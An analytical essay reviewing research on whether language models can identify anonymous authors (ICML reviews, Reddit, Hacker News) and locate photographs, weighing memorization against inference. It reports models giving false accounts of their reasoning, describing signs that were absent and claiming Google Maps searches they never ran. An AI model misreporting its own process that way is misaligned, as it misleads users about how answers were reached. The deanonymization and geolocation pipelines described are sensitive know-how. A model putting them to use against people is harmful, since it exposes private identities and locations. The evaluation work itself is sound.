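Most of the texts were 15,136 peer reviews by 3,342 researchers for the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had ever been public. Hal Daumé III, one of the paper's authors, had access as a program co-chair of the conference. His university's ethics board approved the study, and he ran all the experiments on these reviews himself, without showing the reviews to his colleagues. The companies that run the models received the text of the reviews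 but no names. He scored the answers locally, and the paper gives only overall results.

The table shows the results for Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model, and Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released about seven weeks earlier.

| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.4% | 48.8% |
| Unpublished reviews from six volunteers | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% |
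| Published reviews by named reviewers | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% |
| Research papers on language technology | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% |
| Stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% |

For papers, naming any co-author counts as correct. About half of the published reviews appear to be AI-written, according to the detector Pangram, and the models hardly ever named the reviewer for these. Excluding them raises Fable's accuracy on published reviews to 39.3%. For the ICML reviews, the scoring accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names. Requiring an exact match would lower Fable's score from 55.4% to 50.1%.

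Simple guessing can't produce scores like these. The average ICML reviewer wrote between four and five of the reviews, so a model that always gave the same name would almost never be right. Picking at random from the full list of reviewers would succeed, on average, only once in 3,342 attempts. A more plausible alternative explanation is that the model makes an informed guess based on the topic.

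The comparison between the two models is less secure. Desai and colleagues collected public texts that appeared after September 22, 2026, when Opus 5.5 came out. Fable came out on November 9, after they had finished collecting, so only its stated cutoff of June 2026 suggests that it hadn't seen the texts. Fable also ran at a higher reasoning effort than Opus. Both could have contributed to Fable's score on Reddit, which was almost twice as high as Opus's. Fable's lead was much smaller on the ICML reviews, which neither model could have seen.

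Reddit is the hardest case in one respect, because the model must give the exact username. Accuracy depended on how much the user had posted in the same forum during an earlier 12-month period.

| Posts and comments in the forum | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33.1% | 18.4% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 53.6% | 29.0% |
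| More than 500 | 165 | 68.9% | 36.0% |

The 2.1% is a single comment. The 69% for very active users is high, but all the comments had at least 200 words and most came from technical or academic forums, which is not typical of Reddit. Fable named the writer of 79% of comments in a forum for C++ programmers, but only 13% in one about anthropology. Active users also contributed more comments to the test. If every user counts equally, Fable's overall accuracy falls from 31% to 24%.

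### How much the topic gives away

To test how often a model could name an author from the topic alone, Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers that Pangram classified as human-written. They gave Opus either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked it to name one senior and one junior researcher who worked on that problem. They also gave it the full text and asked for the most likely senior and junior authors. Opus got at least one of the two names right for 12% of papers with the keywords, 53% with the title and abstract, and 76% with the full text.

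Topic therefore explains much of the success on papers, but a few keywords don't convey enough of it. Opus succeeded on 4 of the 34 papers with keywords, 18 with the title and abstract, and 26 with the full text. The full text eliminated half of the errors that remained with the title and abstract, but style may not account for all of that gain, because a full paper also describes methods and datasets and cites earlier work, often the authors' own. The sample is also small, so the 95% interval for the 76% success rate with the full text runs from about 60% to 88%.

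The evidence against topic guessing is much stronger for reviews. Opus named the reviewer 28.4% of the time when given the review itself, on a sample of 789, but 2.0% of the time when given the title and abstract of the paper under review. Knowing who works on a subject evidently helps little in identifying who reviewed a particular paper.

Reviewers sometimes reveal who they are by telling authors to cite the reviewer's own papers. Fable named the reviewer for 80% of the published reviews that cited the reviewer's papers and 17% of the others. However, only 106 of the 1,559 reviews (about 7%) contained such a citation. If ICML reviewers cited themselves as often, these citations could explain at most 7 of the 55 percentage points.

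Desai and colleagues also had Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, rewrite the texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the content. The table shows how well Opus did before and after, averaged over two rewrites.

| Texts | Original | Rewritten | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 38% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 62% |
| Published reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 71% |
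| Stories | 20.1% | 16.4% | 81% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 90% |

This suggests that the answer to the dispute over style and topic depends on the kind of text. Models can identify who wrote a paper almost as easily after it is rewritten, so they must rely mostly on its content. Accuracy on the volunteers' reviews fell by more than 60%, so wording matters a great deal for those. The drop probably exaggerates the role of style, though, because a rewrite can lose revealing details along with the phrasing. It also makes the text look AI-written, which could make a model less likely to name a human author.

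None of these checks covered the ICML reviews, because that would have required changing the ethics approval. The paper's best-known result therefore has the fewest controls. The volunteers' reviews are the closest substitute, since they come from the same field and were also unpublished, but only six people wrote them. Opus identified the two most senior volunteers in 66% of their ordinary reviews, and the other four in 23%.

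Fable guessed each Reddit comment's author five times, and its overall accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%. It was right all five times on 25% of the comments, wrong all five times on 63%, and right on some tries but not others on only 12%. Of the comments it always got wrong, it gave the same name all five times for only about one in eight. A correct answer is therefore rarely a lucky guess among several plausible names.

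The models' own explanations are less useful for working out what they relied on. Piper thought that Claude and ChatGPT made up their reasons after answering. For example, Claude told her that effective altruists are known to love the film she had reviewed, which she doubts. Desai and colleagues, by contrast, used Gemini with Google Search to check facts that four models had cited about ICML reviews. Gemini judged 96% of the claims it could assess to be correct, but a correct claim may still have played no part in a model's answer.

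One of their examples looks very much like derivation. Fable identified a reviewer for the journal *Nature Sustainability* from the reviewer's description of themselves as a wellbeing researcher, a specialist's view of how economic growth affects happiness over the long run, and British spelling with slightly foreign syntax. The first two clues narrow the field to a few people, and the third rules out most of them. Removing the clues one at a time would show whether Fable needed them.

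### Familiarity

In a study by Desai and colleagues, the best predictor of whether a model could identify a person's writing was how familiar it was with that person. They measured familiarity by giving the model only the person's name or username, asking it twice for a rating from 0 to 3, and averaging the answers. Fable named the reviewer for 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and for none of those by people it rated 0.

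On Reddit, Opus's ratings distinguished the accounts it could identify from the others with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the amount a user had posted in the forum. For the ICML reviewers, Desai and colleagues also counted how often each name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in Dolma, a public collection of training text. This count had a correlation of 0.31 with Fable's success, compared with 0.13 for the number of papers a reviewer had published and 0.11 for citations.

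The rating reflects more than what one model has stored, because it also predicts which reviewers another model can name. Opus named 35% of the published reviewers whom Gemini 4 Argon rated at 1.5 or more, and 4.5% of the rest. Both models have probably stored more about people who are more prominent online. The rating is still useful, because anyone can ask a model about their own name to get a rough idea of whether it could recognize their writing.

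A model could show this pattern without recognizing anyone's writing. If it always guessed the most famous person in a field, it would do well on famous people and badly on everyone else, so familiarity would still predict its accuracy. Sotala raised this suspicion, and the steep rise from 0% to 76% doesn't rule it out on its own.

Other results make it unlikely, at least for reviews, that the model simply names the most famous researcher on a topic. Many well-known researchers work on any popular topic in machine learning, so a model that always chose the most famous one could hardly be right about 76% of reviews by people in the top category. Fable's mistakes also don't fit this explanation. On the public texts, it was right 87% of the time when it stated a confidence of at least 25%, and only 0.3% of all its answers were wrong with a confidence of 80% or more. Counting how often the model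 names each well-known researcher for someone else's review on the same topic would test the explanation directly and supply the false-alarm rate that Piper's test lacked.

Another experiment suggests that the models have stored something about how particular people write. Given only a username and a forum, Opus wrote two comments in that user's style, then tried to identify the user from them without being told who it had imitated. It succeeded at least once for 45% of the accounts that it both rated as familiar and could identify from real comments. The rate was 4% for familiar accounts that it could not identify from real comments, and zero for accounts that were neither familiar nor identifiable. Opus must have stored more than the names of the users it identified, but the imitations may have relied on favorite subjects as much as on style, and might not have fooled a human reader.

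Familiarity also means that a single accuracy figure says little about people outside the sample. Of the 1,237 Reddit comments for which Opus gave a usable answer, 397 came from accounts it rated at 1.5 or more. It was right about 43.6% of those and 4.2% of the rest, which gives the overall figure:

(397 × 43.6% + 840 × 4.2%) / 1,237 = 16.8%.

If only one comment in 20 had come from a familiar account, the same model would have scored about 6%. ICML reviewers are mostly researchers who have published papers under their own names, so the 55% figure for them can't be applied to the general public. Piper saw the same thing on a small scale when Claude failed to identify her friends who publish little.

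### Whether extra thinking recovers memories or combines clues

Desai and colleagues then varied the models' reasoning effort on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts. They grouped the accounts by how familiar each model rated them. The table gives accuracy at the lowest and highest settings and the share of the original errors that the extra effort eliminated.

| Familiarity | Fable 5.2, low to maximum | Errors eliminated | Opus 5.5, low to maximum | Errors eliminated |
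|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.0% to 7.7% | 8% | 0.0% to 0.5% | under 1% |
| A little familiar | 8.0% to 38.2% | 33% | 11.2% to 33.6% | 25% |
| Moderately familiar | 69.7% to 84.9% | 50% | 61.0% to 76.0% | 38% |
| Very familiar | 88.1% to 89.0% | 8% | 76.0% to 87.8% | 49% |

Raising Fable's effort setting barely helped with very familiar accounts, but it increased accuracy on slightly familiar ones from 8% to 38%. The paper's text reports a rise from 8.4% to 44.2%, but those figures are for a matched subset of only 19 accounts. Most of the improvement came at the highest effort setting.

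Desai and colleagues conclude that effort helps most when a model knows someone only a little. This is true in percentage points for all three models they tested, but partly because accounts a model knows well leave less room for improvement. Opus and Gemini 4 Argon both eliminated the largest share of their errors on the accounts they knew best.

The gain on slightly familiar accounts has two possible explanations. The model may have stored a weak link between a username and a writing style, which thinking helped it retrieve. Desai and colleagues favor this explanation, by analogy with the finding that thinking helps models recall rare facts. Alternatively, the model may have used its thinking to collect weak clues, such as a profession, a country and a strong opinion about a programming language, and compared them with what it knew about several accounts. Only the second process would be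 derivation in a strict sense.

Both readings predict the failure on unfamiliar accounts, so it doesn't favor the first. A username is an arbitrary string, so a model that hasn't stored it can't work it out, however well it analyzes the comment. Fable's 7.7% at maximum effort is more surprising, and probably means that a model can have stored something even when the rating is zero.

A multiple-choice test could help show whether a model that needs to think before naming an author is retrieving the name or combining clues. The tester would show the model a comment and ten usernames from the same forum, all slightly familiar to the model, so that it no longer had to retrieve the name. If it could now choose correctly without thinking, it had probably been having trouble with retrieval. If it still needed to think, it was more likely combining clues. Guessing would score at least 10%, and more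 if some of the names gave hints, so the tester would have to compare the model's score with that baseline.

A stricter test would use writers whose work has never been public. The tester would put facts about each writer in the prompt and ask which one wrote a new text. The model's weights would contain nothing about these people, so any benefit from extra effort would have to come from using the evidence in the prompt. If that benefit were as large as the one on Reddit, combining clues could explain the Reddit result, but if there were none, recovered memories would be the better explanation. Replacing the model's thoughts with meaningless text of the same length, as Gekhman and colleagues did for simple facts, would also show how much the content of the thinking matters.

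### Adding candidates and search

Giving the model a list of candidates lets it identify people who are absent from its training data. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) describes a small test that does this. The model receives a paper's title and abstract with five possible authors, and divides its confidence among them. The tester then adds candidates to a group, most likely first, until their combined confidence reaches a threshold, and checks whether the group includes the true author. With confidences of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% and a threshold of 50%, the group has two members. Two names picked at random from five would include the author 40% of the time, so the result means little unless the tester also reports the size of the groups.

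Zhang and Zhang (2026) use much larger pools in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, a paper at the language-technology conference ACL. They give a model one text and have it find another by the same person among tens of thousands. The model compares small groups of texts, and the ones it selects go on to further rounds. On anonymized reviews, the accuracy was "well above chance", but it could still be low, since chance is 0.005% if one text in 20,000 is right. The design still suits a test of inference because the model can succeed by comparing the texts, without prior knowledge of the author.

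Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to match people's accounts across websites. Their main experiment used 987 people who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles from Hacker News, a technology forum. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then tried to find each person's account among about 89,000.

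The system first uses a language model to summarize what each person's text reveals about them. It then searches for similar summaries to produce a shortlist, and a language model selects the best match or abstains. Finally, the system rates its confidence in each match so that the researchers can discard the doubtful ones.

Because the system can abstain, it needs two scores. Precision is the share of its answers that are correct. Match rate is the share of all people whom it matches correctly. Researchers call this recall, but this section avoids that term because the score has nothing to do with memory. A stricter confidence threshold raises precision and lowers the match rate. The table gives the match rate at two levels of precision.

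| Method | Match rate at 90% precision | Match rate at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older statistical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search and comparison, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search and comparison, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Desai and colleagues, who used a single text rather than a person's whole posting history. As a rough comparison, Fable's answers on public texts with at least 25% confidence correspond to a match rate of about 22% at 87% precision.

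Lermen and colleagues rely mainly on what people write about, and treat style as a secondary clue. Their success depends heavily on how much content the texts share. In a second experiment, they tried to match users of a general film forum to the same users' activity in smaller film forums, using only opinions about films. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

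The forum posts were old and public, so the models had probably trained on many of them. Lermen and colleagues argue that the benefit of higher reasoning effort is some evidence that memorization doesn't fully explain the results. This evidence is weak because reasoning also helps models recall what they have memorized, and because higher effort made a clear difference in the main experiment only when the researchers required very high precision.

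They also gave an agent open access to the web, and it identified 226 of 338 Hacker News users at 90% precision. It's harder to say what the agent inferred in that experiment, because the users had linked to their real identities in their forum profiles. Unless they had since removed those links, an agent that found the right profile could have followed the link.

Matching gets slowly harder as the pool of candidates grows. At 90% precision, the match rate was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with 89,000, a loss of about 7 percentage points for every tenfold increase. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 45% for a million candidates. They acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly may be easier to match than people trying to hide.

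All of these figures assume that the right person is somewhere in the pool. An investigator usually can't know that, and every anonymous account without a match is another chance to accuse the wrong person. Let π be the share of accounts that have a match, *T* the match rate, *W* the share of matchable accounts that the system matches to the wrong person, and *F* the share of unmatchable accounts for which it names anyone at all. Then

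precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*W* + (1 − π)*F*).

Lermen and colleagues used this formula in a third experiment, which split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part. They report that the system could still match about 9% of matchable users at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. With π = 0.0001 and *T* = 0.09, that precision requires *F* to be at most about one in a million, but they tested only about 5,000 accounts without a match. A single mistake among those would have brought the estimated precision below 5%, so the system must have made none at that threshold. Zero mistakes in 5,000 attempts is compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.06%, at which fewer than 2% of the system's answers would be correct.

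## Testing whether a model can locate a photograph

In 2025 Kelsey Piper gave OpenAI's o3 a photograph of a beach that showed only sand, waves and a cloudy sky. The model located the beach correctly, according to PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* (2025). It may have worked out the location from the sand and waves, or it may have named a popular beach and been lucky. Most tests of photo location score only how close the answer is, so they can't distinguish inference from a lucky guess.

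### What a distance score leaves out

The usual test measures the distance between the model's answer and where the photographer stood. Researchers report the median distance or the share of answers within a fixed radius. *Recognition through Reasoning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the common radii of 25, 200 and 750 km, roughly the scale of a city, a region and a country.

Other tests borrow their scoring from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a Google Street View scene and mark its location on a map. GeoGuessr doesn't publish its formula, but players have worked out that a guess *d* kilometers away on the world map earns about

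5000 × e^(−10*d* / 14,917) points.

A guess 10 km away gets 4,967 points, and one 1,000 km away gets 2,558.

A model might recognize a street from its training data, or it might work out the location from the soil, signs, plants and architecture. Either way, its guess can be the same distance from the true location and get the same score. Measuring distance also misses some mistakes. As Zhang and Wang point out, a model that names the building next door is only about 80 m off, although it has misidentified what the photograph shows.

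### Trials on private photographs in 2025

Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, tested o3 and twelve other models on 500 iPhone photographs they had taken in California, including selfies and pictures of private homes. The median error was 5.5 km for o3 and 37 km for 268 people without experience of the task. o3 placed 14.7% of the photographs within 564 m of their true location, the radius that California's privacy law uses for "precise geolocation", while the people placed 6.0% within that distance.

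The median errors leave out photographs for which a model gave no usable address. GPT-4o's first guesses had the lowest median error in the study, 0.4 km, but it answered for only 13% of the photographs.

Luo and colleagues also combined accuracy and response rate into a score in bits, multiplied by 100. o3 scored 1,628, or about 16 bits. The baseline is very low because it assumes a guess anywhere on Earth's land. Recognizing that a photograph shows California earns about 8.5 bits, but a guesser who knew how the researchers had collected the photographs would earn those bits without looking at the photograph.

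These photographs are private, so the models could not have trained on them. But the same houses and streets may appear in Street View or in property listings, so a model might still recognize the place.

In June 2025, Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists, gave 25 of its own holiday photographs to 20 models and to Google Lens, which looks for similar images online. Lens is a helpful baseline because its result shows roughly how well matching pictures works without reasoning. A few of OpenAI's models narrowly beat Lens, as The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025) notes.

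Bellingcat repeated the test two months later without five photographs it had published in the meantime. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Google's AI Mode, a search product, did best, and that GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, an older OpenAI model. The repeat used only 20 photographs, so a few lucky answers could change the ranking.

Many of the older models placed a photograph of a beach with a Ferris wheel in Scheveningen, a Dutch resort known for its Ferris wheel. The beach was in Noordwijk, further up the coast. A model that had recognized the scene would not have made this mistake, so these models were probably reasoning from the wheel.

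### Leaks that are specific to photographs

Many benchmarks use photographs that have been online for years. In *Perceive to Hypothesize, Verify to Ground*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on IM2GPS3K, a set from 2017, and on PAVED, their own new set of street scenes from places where users of the app Foursquare had checked in.

| Model | Radius | IM2GPS3K | PAVED |
|---|---|---|---|
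| GPT-5.5 | 500 m | 19.2% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25 km | 56.5% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 500 m | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 25 km | 51.2% | 54.7% |

GPT-5.5 came within 500 m of the correct location more than three times as often on the old set as on the new one. Gemini's results were similar on both, which suggests that the old set was not simply easier. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that GPT-5.5 had memorized some of the old photographs, though it may also be unusually weak on street scenes.

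Public photographs are hard to avoid. For *LocationAgent*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 300 photographs from China, partly to prevent test data from leaking into training. But they took them from a puzzle site where users upload pictures for others to locate, so both the photographs and their locations may be public. Captions can leak locations too. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that exact memorization of captions didn't explain why models trained on text and images did better than models trained on images alone, but a model could still remember a caption's content without remembering its wording.

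Digital photographs often contain hidden data, called EXIF, which can include GPS coordinates. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Where on Earth?*, removed this data from their images. Luo and colleagues kept it in their published dataset, so anyone who reuses the photographs has to remove it first. In their test, o3 probably did not read the coordinates, because its typical error would then have been a few meters.

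A photograph can also have its location printed on it. Zhang and Wang had a person and a model independently check 429 street photographs for problems. Nine had GPS coordinates stamped on them by a camera in a vehicle. The person excluded eight, one of them only because of the model's warning, and the model flagged six. Both missed the ninth, which by chance never entered the test. A model may fairly use shop signs and street signs, because they are part of the scene. But a tester who wants to measure reasoning from plants and architecture should separately report results for photographs with readable place names.

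Street View images contain clues that ordinary photographs lack. Expert GeoGuessr players use the camera quality, visible parts of the camera car, and which roads Google has covered. A model that has learned these clues will do better on Street View than on holiday pictures. Testers should hide the address box and road labels that Street View displays.

### Changing a hint while the photograph stays the same

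*GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, September 2026) studies what models do when a user adds a true but vague hint. It covers 109 sites in 30 cities and mostly avoids the best-known landmarks. The photographs come from Mapillary, a collection of street-level pictures taken by volunteers.

The test drew its hints from named places between 0.5 and 6 km from each site. A language model that never saw the photographs rated how often people would use each place to say where they are. The five tested models then received a photograph with the sentence "I took this photo near [place]" and had to name the neighborhood and building. The same photograph appeared with many hints and also with none, so any systematic change in the answers had to come from the hint.

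An answer counted as correct if it was within 1 km of the true location and more specific than the city. Without a hint, the models were right less than half the time at 65 sites, so Zhang and Wang classed the photographs from those sites as uninformative and those from the other 44 as informative. The table shows the median ratio of the model's error to the distance between the true location and the hinted place. A model that repeats the hint gets a ratio of 1.

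| Distance to the hinted place | Uninformative photographs | Informative photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.5 km | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 1.5–3 km | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 3–6 km | 0.90 | 0.24 |

The paper concludes that the answers converge on the hinted place when the photograph is uninformative. This is partly true, but at sites with uninformative photographs the models named the hinted place in only 29.6% of their answers. If 30% of the ratios are exactly 1, the median is also 1 as long as between 20% and 50% of the ratios are lower. The table is therefore compatible with most answers naming a different place.

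A better measure is how quickly the error grows as the hint moves away from the true location. At uninformative sites, the error grew 57% as fast as it would if the models always repeated the hint, compared with 37% at informative sites. The models relied heavily on the hint at uninformative sites and less so at informative ones.

The models repeated the hint about equally often whether or not it was useful. They repeated places that people commonly use to say where they are 24.4% of the time, and places that almost nobody uses 22.9% of the time. Warning the models that the user might be wrong made them repeat the hint less often at all sites, but it raised accuracy by 3.9 points at informative sites and by only 0.5 points at the others, where the models had little other evidence.

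At informative sites, only Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse with a hint, by 8.4 points, when Zhang and Wang used half of the answers to class the sites and the other half to compare accuracy. When they used the same answers for both, three of the models seemed to do worse with a hint, even when the hinted place was nearby. They had classed the sites by accuracy without a hint, so some sites counted as informative only because the models had made lucky guesses there. Those guesses also raised the no-hint accuracy in the comparison, which made the hint look harmful.

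### Checking a claimed location

The second part of *GeoContext* asks a model whether a photograph was taken within 150 m of a named place, a yes-or-no question that a delivery company might ask about a driver's photograph. In the false cases, the named place was between 150 m and 6 km away. It was usually mentioned about as often as the true place, so that a model couldn't reject it only for being obscure.

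Zhang and Wang added two controls, replacing the photograph with one from another continent in the first and with a plain gray image in the second. They decided in advance that the test would be invalid if the models accepted more than 20% of claims with the swapped photographs, or if the acceptance rate with gray images came within 5 points of the rate for false claims in the main test.

The test passed. The models accepted 37.7% of false claims in the main test, 5.0% with swapped photographs and none with gray images. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 18.1% with swapped photographs, which was close to the limit. It accepted 61.1% with the real photographs, so the researchers go too far in inferring that it was largely not using the image.

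Neither control is very demanding. A model can reject a gray image without evaluating the claim, and it can reject a swapped photograph by recognizing that it shows the wrong continent. The controls therefore show that the models used the photographs, but not that they could tell one street from the next. The sensitivity scores measure that ability directly.

| Distance to the falsely claimed place | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-235B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
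|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150–300 m | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 300–700 m | 1.61 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 0.7–1.5 km | 2.16 | 1.24 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 1.5–3 km | 2.34 | 1.44 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| 3–6 km | 2.36 | 1.95 | 1.13 | 1.07 | 0.82 |

A *d′* of 1 corresponds to being right about 69% of the time on both true and false claims. No model reached that score for places just outside the 150 m limit. Zhang and Wang report no human results for the task, so it may be hard partly because the photographs don't always show anything that distinguishes two neighboring streets.

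The models' confidence was little help in spotting their mistakes. They reported at least 80% confidence in 83.8% of the false claims they accepted. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, doing so for 9.8%.

### How scoring errors reversed a result

The yes-or-no task is easy to score because the researchers know both locations. When a model names a place in free text, software has to convert the name into coordinates, and Zhang and Wang found four faults in this step. Together, the faults had reversed their main result.

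- When a model added an alternative name in parentheses, as in "Shibuya (Miyamasuzaka)", the software failed to find the place and used the center of the city.
- A long avenue has no single location, so the software could not tell whether a model meant the right part of it.
- When the software found no match near the city that the model had named, it chose the best-known place of that name anywhere in the world. One answer that nobody could check became an error of 16,609 km.
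- At one site in Paris, the city's central point was only 0.76 km away. Every answer that the software could place no more precisely than "Paris" therefore counted as correct, which raised accuracy at that site by 20.7 points.

All four errors produced plausible totals, and the researchers noticed them only by reading individual answers. Correcting them reduced the share of answers that the software could place only at city level from 51% to 9%. Any test that converts place names into coordinates could have similar problems. A tester should also never use the true location to interpret an ambiguous name. Otherwise, a model that answers "Soho", meaning the one in London, would get credit for a photograph taken in SoHo, New York.

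### Comparing models with expert players

Models now locate street scenes far better than most people. In *GeoAgent* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 km and named the right city half the time, compared with 996 km and 7% for the human reference group. Models still rarely find the exact location. In *ERGeoBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash identified the street 5.4% of the time from a single view and 8.8% of the time when it could move through the scene.

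Experts are harder to beat. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared models with three top GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion, on 500 scenes. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country 91.2% of the time, compared with 90.0%, 96.7% and 97.3% for the players. It did slightly better than one player but got the country wrong about three times as often as the champion. The comparison is rough because each player saw only part of the set and sometimes used a compass that the models lacked.

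*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) gives results for 23 newer models. The models could turn the camera and move along the street, and had to give coordinates within 40 steps. The test included 42 rounds from the finals of the GeoGuessr World Cup. In these rounds, the better of the two finalists' guesses averaged 4,770 points, equivalent to an error of 70 km. The table shows how four of the models did under different conditions.

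| Model | 40 steps | 80 steps | 40 steps, no moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4,352 | 4,594 | 4,646 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,815 | 4,407 | 4,100 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,698 | 2,744 | 3,939 |
| GPT-5.2 | 524 | 767 | 572 |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored best, and scored even higher when it couldn't move. In that condition, the gap between it and the finalists was 124 points, about its standard error in the main test. The finalists had only a minute per round, but they could place their guesses on a map. All 23 models are older than Claude Fable 5.2, so the best current models may do better.

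Many of the low scores come from missing answers. GPT-5.2 often said it didn't know, which scored zero. On 80 other places the researchers chose themselves, it averaged 1,243 points overall but 4,324 on those it answered. Gemini 3.5 Flash improved when it couldn't move, probably because it no longer ran out of steps before answering.

Mao and colleagues also used the 80 places to check for memorization, since models might have trained on broadcasts of the finals. Nineteen of the 23 models scored higher on the researchers' own set of places, so the broadcasts gave no apparent benefit. But the tournament locations may be harder, which could hide a small benefit. Both sets also come from Street View, so the comparison can't rule out that models recognized scenes they had seen elsewhere.

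### Locating photographs with web search

Qian and colleagues tested models with and without web search in a benchmark called *EarthWhere*. In one part, the models saw 500 panoramas and chose each one's country from four options, usually neighboring countries. Search lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on average, and GPT-4o lost 13.2 points. The researchers suggest that these images contained few details worth searching for.

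The other part used 310 images from online videos in which people explain how they worked out where a picture was taken. On questions whose answer was a place name, search raised the average score from 72.2% to 76.9% for images from YouTube, and from 21.4% to 22.8% for images from the Chinese site Bilibili.

Each of these videos reveals the location. A model that searches the web could find the video or a discussion of it and copy the answer, so the improvement with search doesn't prove that search helped models reason. Models may also have trained on transcripts of the videos. The researchers attribute the large gap between the two sites to models knowing Europe and America better than China, but another possible cause is that models trained on more of the YouTube transcripts.

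Search had mixed effects on newer models too. In the test by Mao and colleagues, it helped seven of 13 models on the tournament rounds but only four on the researchers' own places. Kimi K2.5 nearly doubled its tournament score, mainly because it stopped declining to answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash used its steps to search and scored zero in all 42 rounds.

### Whether stated reasons show how a model found the answer

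When models explain their answers, they often point to bollards, road markings or vegetation, much as expert players do. Talreja and colleagues collected 800 explanations from their three experts and had a language model compare them with the models' explanations. The score, from 0 to 100, is high if the two explanations mention the same clues. As a baseline, they gave a model the location but not the photograph and had it invent an explanation.

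| Source of the explanation | Right country | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Other experts | 90.0–97.3% | 56.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.8% | 43.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.2% | 43.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.4% | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.2 (11 billion parameters) | 58.4% | 24.0 |
| Invented without the photograph | not applicable | 18.1 |

Even the best models scored about 13 points below the experts. Llama's explanations were only slightly better than the invented ones, yet it named the right country more than half the time. It must have got useful information from the photographs that its explanations didn't reflect. GPT-4.1 scored highest of the models for its explanations but was much less accurate than Gemini.

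The score measures agreement with the expert rather than truth, so a model gets no credit for a valid clue the expert ignored. But some explanations were plainly false. Models described signs that weren't there and claimed to have used Google Maps when they had no tools. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed a scene in Ukraine but said a search on Google Maps had confirmed the exact spot. Talreja and colleagues also observed that models tended to state their conclusion before justifying it.

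*EarthWhere* gives similar evidence. Qian and colleagues listed the useful clues in each image and scored how many of them a model mentioned, giving more weight to the important ones. The correlation between this score and accuracy was only 0.12 to 0.39, depending on the model. When they raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high on the YouTube images, it mentioned more clues, but its accuracy fell from 81.9% to 75.6%. GPT-5 shows users only a summary of its reasoning, so it may have used clues it didn't mention.

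Asking for more reasons doesn't necessarily help either. Zhang and Wang made three models fill in a checklist of infrastructure, vegetation, architecture, writing and terrain before answering. The models completed it almost every time, but their accuracy didn't change at uninformative sites and rose by a statistically insignificant 1.0 points at the others.

As with text, changing a clue is a better test of whether it mattered. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025) describes an automated version of this test. One model extracts the visual features that the tested model's explanation mentions, an image editor alters them, and the tested model answers the same question again. If the features mattered, both the answer and the explanation should change. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual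 Language Models* (2026) removes whole objects instead. In one example, removing some ducks almost completely changed a model's response to the statement "Children running near ducks."

Street scenes usually contain several clues to their location. *GeoCloak* (2026) presents a privacy tool that finds these clues and removes or replaces them. The paper then measures how well models can still identify the country, state, city and street. The same method could test how a model reached its answer.

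Replacing a clue is more informative than removing it. Suppose a model says a street is in Ukraine and mentions the Cyrillic letters on a bus stop. If the tester blurs the letters and the model no longer says Ukraine, the letters may have mattered, or the blur may have stopped the model from recognizing the scene. If the tester replaces them with Greek letters and the model answers "Greece", it must have used the writing, because no street in its training data could have looked like that. If it still answers "Ukraine", it either had enough other clues or recognized the place.

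## Testing whether a model can combine facts it has stored

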